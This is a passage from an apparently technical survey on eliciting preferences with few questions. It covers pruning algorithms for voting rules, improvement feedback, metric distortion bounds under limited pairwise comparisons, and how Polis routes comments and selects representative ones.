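Pruning doesn't remove every bad case. Shah and Yu prove that the competitive ratio of LevelPruning for the Borda count grows at least as fast as √m and no faster than m^(2/3). A second algorithm lowers the upper bound to 20√m. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, derived this result on its own from the earlier version of the paper.

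The second algorithm works in stages, with g = 1, 2, 4 and so on. At each stage it collects 2g names from every voter and lists the candidates whose average place could still be g or better. There are never more than 2g−1 of these. It then questions voters until it has either found each listed candidate's exact score or shown that the candidate's average place is worse than g. If any candidates have an average place of g or better, the best of them is the winner. The stages up to g take at most 5ng² names in total. If the winner's average place is about g, proving that it won takes about ng names even if the rankings are known in advance, so the ratio is proportional to g. Once g reaches about √m, the algorithm asks for full rankings instead. That takes about nm names, but the proof in such an election would take about n√m even with the rankings known, so the ratio is again about √m.

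Asking everyone for a full ranking already guarantees a ratio of at most m. Because of the factor of 20, 20√m is smaller than m only when there are more than 400 candidates. Shah and Yu prove, using elections with three candidates, that no method can have a ratio below 3. Whether some method keeps the ratio below a fixed number for every m remains open.

For every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the ratio grows in proportion to m. In Shah and Yu's proof, nearly half the voters rank W first and C second. Nearly all the others rank W and C in the last two places, and two of these voters, who prefer W to C, decide which of the two is the Condorcet winner. An organiser who asks for one name at a time may have to go almost to the bottom of nearly half the ballots before finding those two voters. An organiser who knew the ballots in advance would need only one name from each of W's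 supporters and long answers from six other people. The form of the question causes the difficulty, since asking each of the other voters "W or C?" would settle the matter with one answer each. The previous section's knockout finds Condorcet winners efficiently because it uses such questions.

LevelPruning performs much better on real elections. Shah and Yu ran it on at least 7,000 elections for each rule from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The median ratio was usually close to 2, including for the Condorcet rules, and did not clearly rise with the number of candidates. Pruning helped most under the Borda count. It made no difference under k-approval, because until everyone has named k candidates, nearly any unnamed candidate could still be in place k.

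The remaining gap comes largely from not knowing which voters to question. Under the Condorcet rules, the shortest proofs mostly use answers from the winner's supporters, who name the winner early and so rank it above every candidate they haven't named. LevelPruning cannot identify these supporters in advance, so it questions most voters to the same depth.

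## Asking people to improve on a suggestion

Choosing a favourite from a long list is hard, but people can often improve on a suggestion, for example by editing a language model's draft or correcting a robot's path. *Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback* (Micha and Varsamis, 2025) studies which voting rules an organiser can compute from such improvements. Machine-learning researchers already used them in coactive learning, where a system proposes an option and the user returns a better one, to learn what a single user likes. Micha and Varsamis instead consider a population whose members disagree.

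In Micha and Varsamis's model, each person has a ranking of all m candidates, and the organiser shows them one candidate. If it is their favourite, they keep it. Otherwise they return a candidate they like better, from at most w places higher in their ranking. With a window of w = 5, someone who ranks the suggestion twelfth returns one of the candidates in places 7 to 11. A response pattern gives the probability of each answer, which depends only on the places of the suggested and returned candidates in the person's ranking. The pattern is the same for everyone. Under uniform choice, for example, people pick each candidate in the window with equal probability. Micha and Varsamis expect w to be much smaller than m in practice, because people put limited effort into a correction.

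As with subset queries, the idealised organiser learns the exact share of the population that gives each answer to each suggestion.

### Keeping and returning

With w = 1, people always return the candidate directly above the suggestion. The ten voters from the first section would answer as follows:

| Candidate shown | Keep it | Return A | Return B | Return C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 0 | 4 |
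| B | 4 | 5 | – | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 | – |

The "Keep it" column contains the plurality scores, 6, 4 and 0. It gives these scores for any number of candidates and any window, since people keep a suggestion exactly when it is their favourite. The organiser can therefore find the plurality winner by asking about each candidate once, although no method can guarantee finding the winner from rankings of smaller subsets.

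However, counting first places this way takes many more people than asking them to name their favourites. Someone who replaces the suggestion usually doesn't reveal their favourite, so estimating each candidate's share of first places to within three percentage points takes about a thousand people per candidate, rather than a thousand in total.

The other three columns add up to 6, 9 and 5, the numbers of voters who do not put A, B and C last. These are the veto scores. When w = 1, every candidate except the one in last place is the answer to exactly one suggestion, the candidate directly below it. Counting how often people return each candidate therefore gives the points (1, 1, …, 1, 0).

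### The scoring rules that improvement feedback can compute

A wider window changes these points. Each place has a return score, which is the sum of the probabilities that a voter returns the candidate in that place, taken over all the lower-ranked candidates the organiser might show.

Suppose there are eight candidates, w = 2 and people choose uniformly. A voter returns their favourite whenever they see their second choice, and half the time when they see their third, so first place has a return score of 1.5. The candidate in second place is the answer half the time when the voter sees their third choice and half the time when they see their fourth, for a score of 1. The same calculation gives 1 for places three to six. Seventh place gets only 0.5, because only the candidate in eighth place can lead to it. The complete list is

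(1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0).

If the organiser shows every candidate equally often, the candidate that people return most is the winner under this scoring rule. The organiser can also combine the return counts with the keep counts, which changes only the points for first place. Micha and Varsamis proved that, for m ≥ 6 and w ≤ m/2 − 2, the only computable scoring rules are plurality, the rule given by the return scores, and combinations of the two. For every other scoring rule, no algorithm can guarantee finding the winner with probability above 1/m.

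In the eight-candidate example, this means that no computable rule can distinguish a second place from a sixth. With a thousand candidates and w = 5, the return scores are about

(2.28, 1.48, 1.18, 1.05, 1, …, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0),

and all 991 places from the fifth to the 995th earn exactly one point. Few organisers would choose such a rule deliberately. They also don't control it, because the return scores depend on how people improve on suggestions. An organiser can count the returns without knowing the response pattern, but then doesn't know which scoring rule the count represents.

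Widening the window changes the second rule but does not add a third. Under uniform choice, the characterisation holds for every w up to m−1. Micha and Varsamis left open whether it also holds for all other response patterns. If every voter always named their favourite, the answers would contain only first places, and plurality would be the only scoring rule that could be computed from them.

The limits can disappear when there are very few candidates. For three candidates and w = 1, adding plurality's (1, 0, 0) to veto's (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 0), which is the Borda count. In the table above, the keeps and returns add up to 12 for A, 13 for B and 5 for C, which are the Borda scores from the first section.

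### Why a Condorcet winner can stay hidden

Improvement feedback can fail to identify a Condorcet winner that pairwise comparisons would always identify, even though every improvement reveals that somebody prefers one candidate to another.

Take eight candidates, w = 2 and uniform choice again. Half the voters put A second and B last, and the other half put B fifth and A last. Everyone ranks the other six candidates in random order in the remaining places.

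Nobody keeps A or B, since neither is anyone's favourite. Nobody returns one when shown the other, because they are always more than two places apart. People shown A return each of the six others equally often, as do people shown B. People shown one of the six return A as often as B, because second and fifth place both have a return score of 1. Exchanging A and B on every ballot therefore changes none of the answers, even though A averages 3 Borda points per voter and B averages 1.5.

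Micha and Varsamis combine relabelled copies of this electorate to make any chosen candidate win, as Halpern and colleagues did for plurality. In the example, the chosen candidate beats every rival by about 52.7% to 47.3%. This gives eight indistinguishable electorates, each with a different Condorcet winner, so no algorithm can guarantee finding the winner with probability above 1/8.

The same approach, with A and B in other places, shows why so few scoring rules are computable. We can always adjust the sizes of the two groups of voters so that people return A and B equally often. As with subset queries, a computable rule must then give A and B equal scores. The points for every place from second to second-last must therefore be proportional to the return scores, counting last place as zero. The points for first place are unconstrained because A and B never occupy it, so plurality can be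 added in any amount.

Under uniform choice, the impossibility for Condorcet winners holds for every window when there are at least 13 candidates. Under other response patterns, it holds when m ≥ 6 and w ≤ m/2 − 2, except for patterns whose return scores fall in equal steps from second place to last, as Borda points do. For those patterns, the organiser can use the keeps to correct the points for first place and so compute the Borda count.

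Knowing the Borda scores helps a little. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every rival, so its Borda score is above average. At least one candidate's score is not above average, so the organiser can rule that candidate out and choose at random among the rest. This picks the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1/(m−1), slightly better than 1/m. A deterministic method still can't always find the Condorcet winner, under this pattern or any other, when m ≥ 6 and w ≤ m − 4.

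The exception probably matters little in practice, because it requires w to be greater than m/4. With a thousand comments, people would have to be willing to jump more than 250 places. People shown a low-ranked candidate can move up at most w places, so when w is small, the lower places collect too many answers to fit the pattern.

### When improvements beat pairs

Despite these results, improvement feedback sometimes did better than pairwise comparisons in Micha and Varsamis's simulations, even for the Borda count and the Copeland rule. The simulated elections had 20 candidates and between 50 and 1,000 people, each of whom answered one random question. The question was a pairwise comparison in one version and a request for an improvement, with w = 5 and uniform choice, in the other. To compare the two, they divided the selected candidate's true score by the true winner's and averaged this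 ratio over 500 runs.

They turned every answer into pairwise comparisons. If someone saw A and returned B, that counted as one vote for B over A. If someone kept A, that counted as a vote for A over each of the other 19 candidates.

| How the rankings arose | Which question did better |
|---|---|
| Every ranking equally likely | No difference |
| Plackett–Luce, with random strengths between 0 and 1 | Pairwise comparison |
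| Mallows, with φ = 1/3 | Improvement |

The results were similar for other window sizes, and for response patterns in which people favoured smaller improvements.

Micha and Varsamis attribute the Mallows result to the keeps. On average, one random suggestion in 20 is the person's favourite, so a thousand people produce about 50 keeps whatever their preferences are. In a Mallows model with φ = 1/3, two-thirds of voters share the same favourite, so about 33 of those keeps go to one candidate, and each counts as 19 votes. That candidate is very likely to be the Borda and Copeland winner too. In the Plackett–Luce elections, the strongest candidate typically has only about a tenth of the first places, so it gets about five keeps, which barely separates it from the next few candidates.

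The impossibility proof uses electorates balanced so that the answers cancel out. Electorates drawn at random from a Mallows model with strong agreement are very different. Improvement feedback succeeds here, as ballots with a single name often do, because the plurality winner usually wins under the other rules too.

When the rules disagree, collecting more answers may not help if the organiser treats them as pairwise votes. For the ten voters, the answers in the table give A 11 votes to 4 against B and 7 to 4 against C, while B beats C by 13 to 1. A then has the highest estimated Borda score, although B is the true Borda winner, and the mistake would remain if a million people with the same opinions answered. The four voters who rank B first and A last never report directly that they prefer B to A, because they return C when they see A.

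The effort needed to answer one question also depends on the type of question. A pairwise comparison requires reading two candidates, but someone who keeps a suggestion has to know that none of the other 19 is better.

### Edits as votes

Real edits resemble the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats a draft that the user leaves alone as an "empty edit", which corresponds to keeping a candidate. It also allows for users who improve a draft but stop far short of the best version, much as a small window does. Each edit produces a preference pair, with the edited text preferred to the original.

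But the voting results assume a fixed list of candidates, and an edited draft is usually a text that nobody else has seen. If a thousand people edit the same email, they may produce a thousand different emails, and there are no shares to count until somebody groups similar versions. The model fits better when people choose among existing options, such as possible robot paths.

An edit may also reflect something other than a preference. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians could edit notes drafted by an AI system. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change unsupported by the information given to the model. For example, a doctor might add a test result that the model never received. This improves the note, but it doesn't show that the doctor would have preferred a model that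 guessed the result. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits like these, the models produced more unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported and purely personal edits largely prevented this while keeping much of the improvement from training.

A voting rule, by contrast, should keep personal edits. If some doctors want bullet points and others want prose, the vote is supposed to settle that disagreement, and filtering out their edits would discard their preferences.

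### Asking for objections

An organiser can achieve more with reactions to a proposal by looking for any acceptable outcome instead of the winner under a particular rule. *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) considers a committee with k seats. Suppose a group is large enough to deserve a certain number of seats, but its members together approve fewer committee members than that. If they all approve some candidate who was left out, they can object by naming that candidate. The organiser then keeps the candidate in every later proposal.

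Connor proved that this method needs at most k rejected proposals for a k-seat committee, regardless of the number of candidates. The bound doesn't count the work of finding the objections. Members of an under-represented group have to find one another and a candidate they all approve, which could be difficult when there are many candidates.

The number of proposals needed can depend heavily on how much each objection reveals. In Liu, Kempe and Micha (2026), *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback*, an organiser proposes ways to divide items among people, seeking a division in which removing one item from the envied person's share would end any envy. If each objection identifies who envies whom, and the value of a share is the sum of its items' values, the number of proposals needed is polynomial in the number of people and items. If people report only that the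 division is unfair, the number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of people.

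## Choosing well when nobody can be asked much: approximation by distance

If an organiser will accept a nearly best candidate instead of a rule's exact winner, they need a way to measure how well a candidate serves the voters. But the voters report only which candidates they prefer, not by how much.

Metric distortion is one such measure. It treats voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that voters prefer nearer candidates. The space can be a left–right line or have any number of dimensions, as long as a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance from all the voters. The organiser sees the voters' answers but not the distances, and many arrangements of points fit the same answers. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) describes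 the measure as a game in which the rule picks a candidate and an adversary then picks, from the arrangements that fit, the one that makes the choice look worst. The candidate's distortion is its total distance in that arrangement divided by the best candidate's. A rule's distortion is its worst result over all elections, so a rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best candidate.

Suppose half the voters prefer A to B, the other half prefer B to A, and the rule elects A. In the worst arrangement, the two candidates are 2 units apart, A's supporters are halfway between them, and B's supporters are at B. The average distance is 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, so the distortion is 3. Electing B could produce the same distortion if the positions were reversed, so no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3. Sun and Zhu (2026) point out in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* that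 there would be no guarantee without the triangle inequality, because A's supporters might barely care who wins while B's supporters care a great deal.

More generally, if a share p of voters prefers the elected candidate to some rival, the elected candidate's total distance from the voters is at most 2/p − 1 times the rival's. In the ten-voter election from the first section, 60% prefer A to each rival, so A's distortion is at most 2.33. Only 40% prefer B to A, and B's distortion is 4. By this measure A is the safer choice, even though B wins the Borda count.

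Other papers, including *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* and *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion using voters' utilities without assuming any distances. The numbers below all use the distance-based definition.

### What complete rankings can guarantee

The Copeland rule has distortion 5. Its winner W has the most head-to-head wins, so W beats every other candidate X either directly or in two steps, by beating someone who beats X. Otherwise X would beat W and everyone W beats, and so have more wins than W. If W beats X directly, W's total distance from the voters is at most 3 times X's. If W beats X in two steps, it is at most 5 times X's.

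Plurality's distortion is 2m − 1, and the Borda count's distortion also grows with m. An organiser with good estimates for every pair can therefore get a much better guarantee from Copeland than from Borda.

In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves the optimum of 3. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, plurality veto. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, and each removes a point from the candidate they like least among those that still have points. The last candidate to run out of points wins. In the ten-voter election A starts with 6 points, B with 4 and C with none. B's four supporters can remove at most four of A's points before B runs out, so A wins whatever order the voters go in.

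The proof that this guarantees 3 is short. Each veto by a voter v removes a point that some voter u gave to their favourite, F, and over the whole count every voter plays each role once. The winner W still had points when v chose, so v likes W at least as much as F. For any other candidate Y, the distance from v to W is therefore at most the distance from v to F, which is at most the sum of the distances from v to Y, Y to u, and u to F. Since u is at least as close to F as to Y, this sum is at most the distance from v to Y plus twice the distance from u to Y. Adding this up over all vetoes shows that W's total distance from the voters is at most three times Y's.

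### Ten comparisons each

Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024), in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, asked how low distortion can be when each voter answers only q pairwise comparisons. They had Polis and RLHF in mind, where q is far smaller than the number of candidates, m. They proved that no method can guarantee distortion below m/q − 1, however the questions are chosen. With a thousand candidates and ten comparisons per voter, this lower bound is 99.

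The proof uses a candidate that few voters were asked about. Together, the voters answer qn comparisons. Each comparison involves two candidates, so the m candidates appear 2qn times in total, and some candidate X appears in at most 2qn/m comparisons. In the example, at most 2% of voters compare X with another candidate.

Suppose the organiser elects somebody else. The 98% who never saw X may all stand where X stands, with the other candidates together at a point 2 away and the remaining 2% of voters halfway between. Any answers the voters gave fit this arrangement, because the halfway voters are equally far from every candidate and the 98% compared only candidates that are equally far from them. The average distance is 0.02 to X and 1.98 to the winner, a ratio of 99. If the organiser elects X instead, the 98% may stand with the other candidates, and the ratio is again 99.

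Adding voters doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the share of them who saw X. Giving some voters more questions and others fewer doesn't help either, as long as the average stays at q.

### A method that asks each person once

Ebadian and colleagues also found a method whose guarantee grows no faster than m/q. It never needs a voter to come back, which suits a website:

1. Take q+1 candidates and a new batch of voters.
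2. Each voter in the first half of the batch names a favourite among these candidates, using q comparisons, and that favourite gets a point.
3. The second half has one voter fewer. Each of them removes a point from the candidate they like least among those that still have points.
4. The one candidate with a point left goes on to face q new candidates and a new batch of voters.

With m = 1,000 and q = 10, this takes 100 batches, each with 1% of the voters. Ebadian and colleagues' argument then guarantees a distortion of at most 401 for a large electorate. The best possible distortion is between 99 and 401.

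The argument links the winner W to any other candidate Y through chains of voters. If one voter prefers W to U and another prefers U to Y, then the distance between W and Y is at most twice the sum of those two voters' distances from Y. The same holds for longer chains, provided no voter appears twice. Each batch has half as many separate chains from its winner to each loser as it has voters. Because every batch consists of new people, chains from different batches can be joined end to end. The final winner therefore has at least n/200 separate chains to Y, and each adds at least half the distance between W and Y to Y's cost. W's cost exceeds Y's by at most n times that distance, so the ratio of W's cost to Y's is at most 401.

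### What a question may depend on

The method above uses other people's answers to decide which candidates a voter sees, and the voter's own answers to decide the next pair. A platform may be unable or unwilling to do one or both. Ebadian and colleagues worked out how each restriction changes the guarantee. The last column shows the lowest distortion that, according to their proofs, any deterministic method could guarantee with 1,000 candidates and ten comparisons per voter.

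| A question may depend on | Example | How the best guarantee grows | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voter's own answers and other people's | A site that picks every pair live | m/q | 99 |
| Other people's answers only | A page that shows ten pairs at once | between m/q and m/q + log m | 99 |
| The voter's own answers only | A survey that everyone takes at the same time | m²/q², up to a factor of log² q | 4,995 |
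| Neither | A printed questionnaire | m²/q | 99,899 |

The organiser can show each batch ten pairs at once, with no candidate in more than one pair, and drop the loser of each. This takes 104 batches instead of 100 and weakens the guarantee for a large electorate only slightly, from 401 to 417.

The organiser can end up with a far worse winner by fixing all the questions in advance, without using other voters' answers. Some pair X and Y among the 499,500 then goes to at most one voter in 49,950. Suppose X wins every comparison it appears in and Y loses only to X. Electing anyone but X could be infinitely worse than electing X, since every voter might stand exactly at X. But if the organiser elects X, nearly every voter might stand at Y, because so few compared the two. On a live site, the organiser could see that X and Y were both winning and ask later visitors to compare them.

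When each question may depend on the voter's own earlier answers, ten comparisons are enough to rank six candidates, which settles 15 pairs instead of ten. The improvement is limited because the voter still can't learn which candidates did well with other people.

A designer might accept a worse guarantee for other reasons. Ebadian and colleagues mention fairness, because a participant's experience doesn't depend on when they arrive if the questions don't depend on other people's answers.

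### When the questions go out at random

These lower limits do not apply to an organiser who assigns questions at random. The figure of 99 comes from a case where the 2% of voters who saw X are the same 2% who are indifferent to it. A worst-case analysis allows this because a deterministic method's questions are predictable, so the adversary can make the voters who will be asked about X indifferent to it.

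With random assignment, the people who see X are a random sample of all voters. Suppose there are 5,000 voters, so about 100 of them see X, and 98% of the population holds the same position as X. The probability that all 100 come from the other 2%, who are indifferent, is about 1 in 10^170. Almost all of the 100 will report that they prefer X. The two conclusions differ because, in the worst case, people's opinion of a candidate can depend on whether the organiser asks them about it, and random assignment rules that out.

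Random dictatorship elects the favourite of one randomly chosen voter, and its expected distortion is below 3. With a thousand voters and a thousand candidates, finding that voter's favourite takes 999 comparisons, or about one per voter on average. By contrast, a deterministic method that asks each voter for one comparison can't guarantee a distortion below 999. However, the guarantee for random dictatorship holds only on average over the draw, and Kempe notes that most organisations are reluctant to settle important decisions by lot.

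The organiser can also use the lottery only to choose which voters to ask, not to pick the winner. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, showed that if a random sample of voters rank all the candidates, applying Copeland to the sample gives a distortion of at most 5 + ε with high probability. The required sample size grows like log(m)/ε² and does not depend on the size of the electorate. A sample that grows like m/ε² lowers the bound to 3 + ε. By contrast, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, proved that a deterministic method with a distortion of at most 5 must in the worst case hear from at least a third of all voters, even with only two candidates.

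### How many random visitors it takes

The proof for Copeland uses only the share of people who prefer each candidate in a pair, so it also applies when each person compares just a few random pairs. If the winner of every comparison in the sample is preferred to the loser by at least a share p of the whole population, the distortion is at most 2/p + 1. For p = 0.4, that bound is 6. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs, and by Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,000 independent answers per pair are enough for the condition to hold for all of them with probability 0.999. A thousand people who each rank all the candidates would supply those answers. If each person compares only ten pairs, about 50 million people are needed.

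The printed questionnaire, last in the table, therefore works well if the organiser assigns the pairs at random and has a vast electorate, but few platforms have that many voters. The knockout from the section on Condorcet winners needs far fewer people. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, with exact majorities, its m − 1 contests guarantee a distortion of at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 (where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), which is 21 for a thousand candidates. No guarantee is possible with fewer than m − 1 contests.

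Sampling raises the figure only slightly. Suppose a new random sample of about 2,800 people decides each contest. With probability 0.999, every contest's winner has the support of at least 45% of the population, and the guarantee rises to about 23. If each visitor votes in up to ten contests from the same round, the whole knockout requires about 280,000 visitors.

The order of the contests matters much more here than it does in finding a Condorcet winner. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) studies elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and voters compare only the current winner with the newcomer. If the majority decides each round, the distortion after T candidates can reach 2T − 1, or 1,999 for a thousand candidates, even when everybody votes. Each newcomer can be slightly worse than the candidate it replaces, and these losses accumulate. Requiring newcomers to win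 by a large margin reduces the growth to order √T, and no deterministic rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Fujii and colleagues' best method picks one voter at random and follows that voter's preferences in every round. They show that its distortion is 3 if the adversary fixes all the positions beforehand, and 5 if the adversary sees each winner before placing the next candidate. People on a real platform who write new comments after seeing which ones are ahead are in a similar position to the second adversary.

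An organiser who knows the exact share for every pair can now use a better rule than Copeland. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, constructed one with distortion 3.83. They also proved that no deterministic rule based only on these shares can have distortion below 3.18, so complete rankings still have some advantage.

Random assignment protects the organiser only if people answer the questions they receive. If those who dislike a topic close the page, participation again depends on opinion. Suppose a rule has distortion D among the people who answer, and a share e of the population doesn't. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the rule's distortion for the whole population is at most D + (D + 1) × e/(1 − e). For D = 5, this bound is 5.7 if a tenth of the population is missing, 11 if half is missing and 299 if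 98% is missing. In that last case, an organiser who can't assume that the missing people resemble the others has guarantees as poor as the worst-case ones.

### Ballots that leave the same places blank

Random sampling also can't make up for a ballot that leaves out the same places in every voter's ranking. Kempe proved that if voters report only which of m candidates hold k fixed places in their rankings, such as the top k, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below (2m − k)/k. This bound is 9.7 for sixteen candidates and three names, as on the San Francisco ballots, and 199 for a thousand candidates and ten names.

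Suppose each voter names k favourites, and each of the m candidates is named by the same share of voters, k/m. Whichever candidate wins, the voters who named it may stand halfway between it and the other candidates, while all other voters stand at the same point as the other candidates. The winner's total distance from the voters is then (2m − k)/k times that of any other candidate. This is the same arrangement as before, except that a voter's own opinion now decides whether the ballot mentions the winner.

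Kempe has a similar result for any ballot that lets each voter send b bits in a single round. The distortion is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, so with a thousand candidates and 100-bit messages it is still at least about 19. This bound assumes that the same message means the same thing from every voter. It doesn't apply when an organiser gives different people different pairs, because "I prefer the one on the left" then means something different for each voter.

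Anagnostides and colleagues showed that top-k ballots can guarantee a distortion of at most 6m/k + 1, about three times Kempe's lower bound. Sun and Zhu showed that when voters name their top two and there are at least six candidates, the best possible distortion is exactly m − 1, which equals Kempe's bound. For sixteen candidates, asking for a second name lowers the best guarantee from 31 to 15. That seems a large improvement for one more name, although 15 is still a poor guarantee.

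### Letting voters hear from one another first

If voters can answer in more than one round, a deterministic method can guarantee a small constant distortion without complete rankings. The method in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) begins with a poll of everyone's favourite. Each voter then approves candidates down their ranking from the top, stopping once the approved candidates together have at least 38.2% of the first-place votes. The candidate with the most approvals wins, and the distortion is at most 4.24. Among the ten voters, A has 60% of the first-place votes and B has 40%, so everyone approves only their favourite and A wins by 6 to 4.

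The poll is essential because the distortion has no upper limit if everyone simply approves a fixed number of favourites. Polling a modest random sample gives almost the same guarantee as polling everyone. But the number of comparisons each voter makes still grows in proportion to m, which is less work than a complete ranking but far more than ten questions when there are a thousand comments.

Chen and colleagues spread the work over more rounds. Voters first name their favourites, and those who share a favourite form a group. Several groups then merge, their members rank the groups' winners, and plurality veto picks one of them. This repeats until one group remains. With r rounds, the distortion is at most 2r − 1. For a thousand candidates and four rounds, that is 7, and after the first round nobody ranks more than ten candidates at a time. The first round is the hardest because voters must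 find a favourite among all thousand.

All these guarantees also require that each candidate be seen by at least one voter. If nobody sees a comment, it could be the one everyone would have preferred, so the distortion has no upper limit, even with random assignment. Ebadian and colleagues raise this problem for versions of Polis that could choose any statement in ordinary language, not only those that participants submit. Such a platform would need either further assumptions, for example that a few numerical features of a statement determine how people respond to it, or questions that reveal more than pairwise comparisons do.

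## Polis and recommender systems: people who rate a few items out of thousands

Polis shows each participant one comment at a time, and the participant clicks agree, disagree or pass. It doesn't ask anyone to rank or compare comments. Participants can also write their own comments of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The organiser usually writes a few comments to start the conversation, and decides whether new ones appear at once or only after approval.

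Agree votes show how much support a comment has in absolute terms, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out. Pairwise comparisons don't, because a comment can win most of its comparisons even though most people dislike it, as long as they dislike the others more. Agree votes are worse at setting priorities, because someone who agrees with thirty comments hasn't said which of them matters most. In *Polis* (2021), the platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, accept that the pairwise site described earlier, All Our Ideas, is better at ranking ideas.

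The best-known Polis conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015, as part of a public consultation on regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part and wrote nearly 200 comments. They divided into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants voted on an average of 10.57 comments each, or about 5% of the total.

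Polis participants often vote on only a small share of the comments. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. In the open-ended ones, where new comments kept arriving, the typical participant voted on 15% of the comments available. In those where the organiser let few new comments through, the typical participant voted on 93%. People in the two kinds of conversation cast similar numbers of votes in their first session, about 27 and 33, so the percentages differ mainly because the open-ended conversations had more comments.

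### How Polis chooses the next comment

Suppose V people have voted on a comment, of whom A agreed and P passed. Polis gives the comment the weight

[ (A+1)/(V+2) × (1 − (P+1)/(V+2)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−V/5)) ]²

and picks each participant's next comment at random, in proportion to the weights of the comments they haven't voted on. The first factor favours comments that people agree with. The next one reduces the weight of comments that many people pass on, because passes often mean that a comment is unclear or irrelevant. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, published by the non-profit behind Polis, mentions a debate over whether this also penalises experts who use technical language. E measures how strongly a comment separates participants on a map of opinions that the software builds from their votes. The last factor starts at 9 for a new comment and falls towards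 1 as votes come in.

The formula gives much more weight to comments that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that, for equal E, a comment with ten agree votes has 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes. With thirty votes each, the ratio is 961.

Luck can produce a similar gap. Suppose a comment divides the population evenly and nobody passes. The first five voters will all agree about one time in 32, and will all disagree equally often. For equal E, a comment that starts with five agreements has 36 times the weight of one that starts with five disagreements, although both have the same support in the population, and the second comment gets few chances to recover.

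Until January 2018, Polis chose comments with equal probability instead of using this formula, including in the Taiwanese conversation. A bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff found that 82% of comments with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, and suggests using the bug as a natural experiment to measure how much the formula affects such figures.

### Which comments represent the participants?

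At the end of a conversation, the organiser wants a short list of k comments. The obvious method, taking those with the highest share of agree votes, can leave out a large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, all k comments can come from the first set.

Polis also scores each comment by its support across groups. It sorts participants into groups with similar votes, estimates the share of each group that agrees with the comment, and multiplies these shares. A comment with 60% support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 95% in one group and 10% in the other scores 0.095. This score identifies points of agreement but doesn't help represent a minority whose views nobody else shares. To show what each group thinks, Polis also lists the comments that best distinguish it from the others, but this doesn't formally guarantee representation.

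Both methods depend on how the software forms the groups. It considers only two to five groups. Each update starts from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

We can apply justified representation without defining the groups beforehand. We treat the n participants as voters who approve some of the m comments, and the list as a committee with k seats. A group of at least n/k voters is large enough to deserve a seat. If its members all approve the same comment, at least one of them must approve something on the list.

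Suppose an organiser wants to choose three comments. Six of ten participants agree with W, X and Y, and the other four agree only with Z. The three most popular comments are W, X and Y, none of which the four agree with. Since n/k is 10/3, a group of four is large enough to deserve a comment they agree with. Replacing Y with Z gives them one, and the six still have W and X.

The requirement is weak because a group counts as represented if just one member approves a comment on the list. If one of the four also agreed with a comment V that nobody else liked, the list W, X, V would pass, although the other three would approve nothing on it. Three of ten participants are too few to be guaranteed a comment of their own. A stronger condition, extended justified representation, gives larger groups more protection. If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ comments, at least one of them must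 approve at least ℓ comments on the list.

### Why a questionnaire fixed in advance doesn't work

Checking for representation requires knowing which people approve which combinations of comments. Suppose k = 2 and only three comments, D, E and F, have any support. Half the participants agree only with D, and the other half agree with both E and F. Each comment has 50% support, but the list must include D, because half the participants agree with D and nothing else. Someone who knew only the three percentages would have to choose two comments at random, and would leave out D a third of the time.

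An exact query again returns population shares, here the share that approves each combination of the t comments in the query, so a query that contains two of the three comments shows whether the same people support both. If the organiser doesn't know which three of a thousand comments matter, covering every pair with queries chosen in advance takes at least 2,629 queries of twenty comments each. An organiser who can use earlier answers needs only 51, because fifty queries cover all the comments once and reveal the three with support, and one more asks about those three together.

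With more seats, a method may need to ask about larger combinations of comments. For k = 6, Halpern and colleagues constructed an electorate with seven comments in which a third of the voters support each comment and a ninth support both comments in any pair. Leaving out one particular comment violates justified representation, but queries about fewer than three of the seven comments cannot identify which one. A computer search found more elaborate electorates of this kind. With enough seats, any method that fixes its questions in advance needs at least order m¹¹ queries, and with fewer, its probability of failure can be arbitrarily close to 1.

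With a thousand comments, showing every combination of eleven to somebody, twenty comments at a time, would take more than 10²⁰ queries, which is infeasible. The bound holds even when the answers are exact, so recruiting more people doesn't help. But this is the worst case, and a fixed questionnaire may still do well when opinions follow a simpler pattern.

### Using earlier votes to choose the next comments

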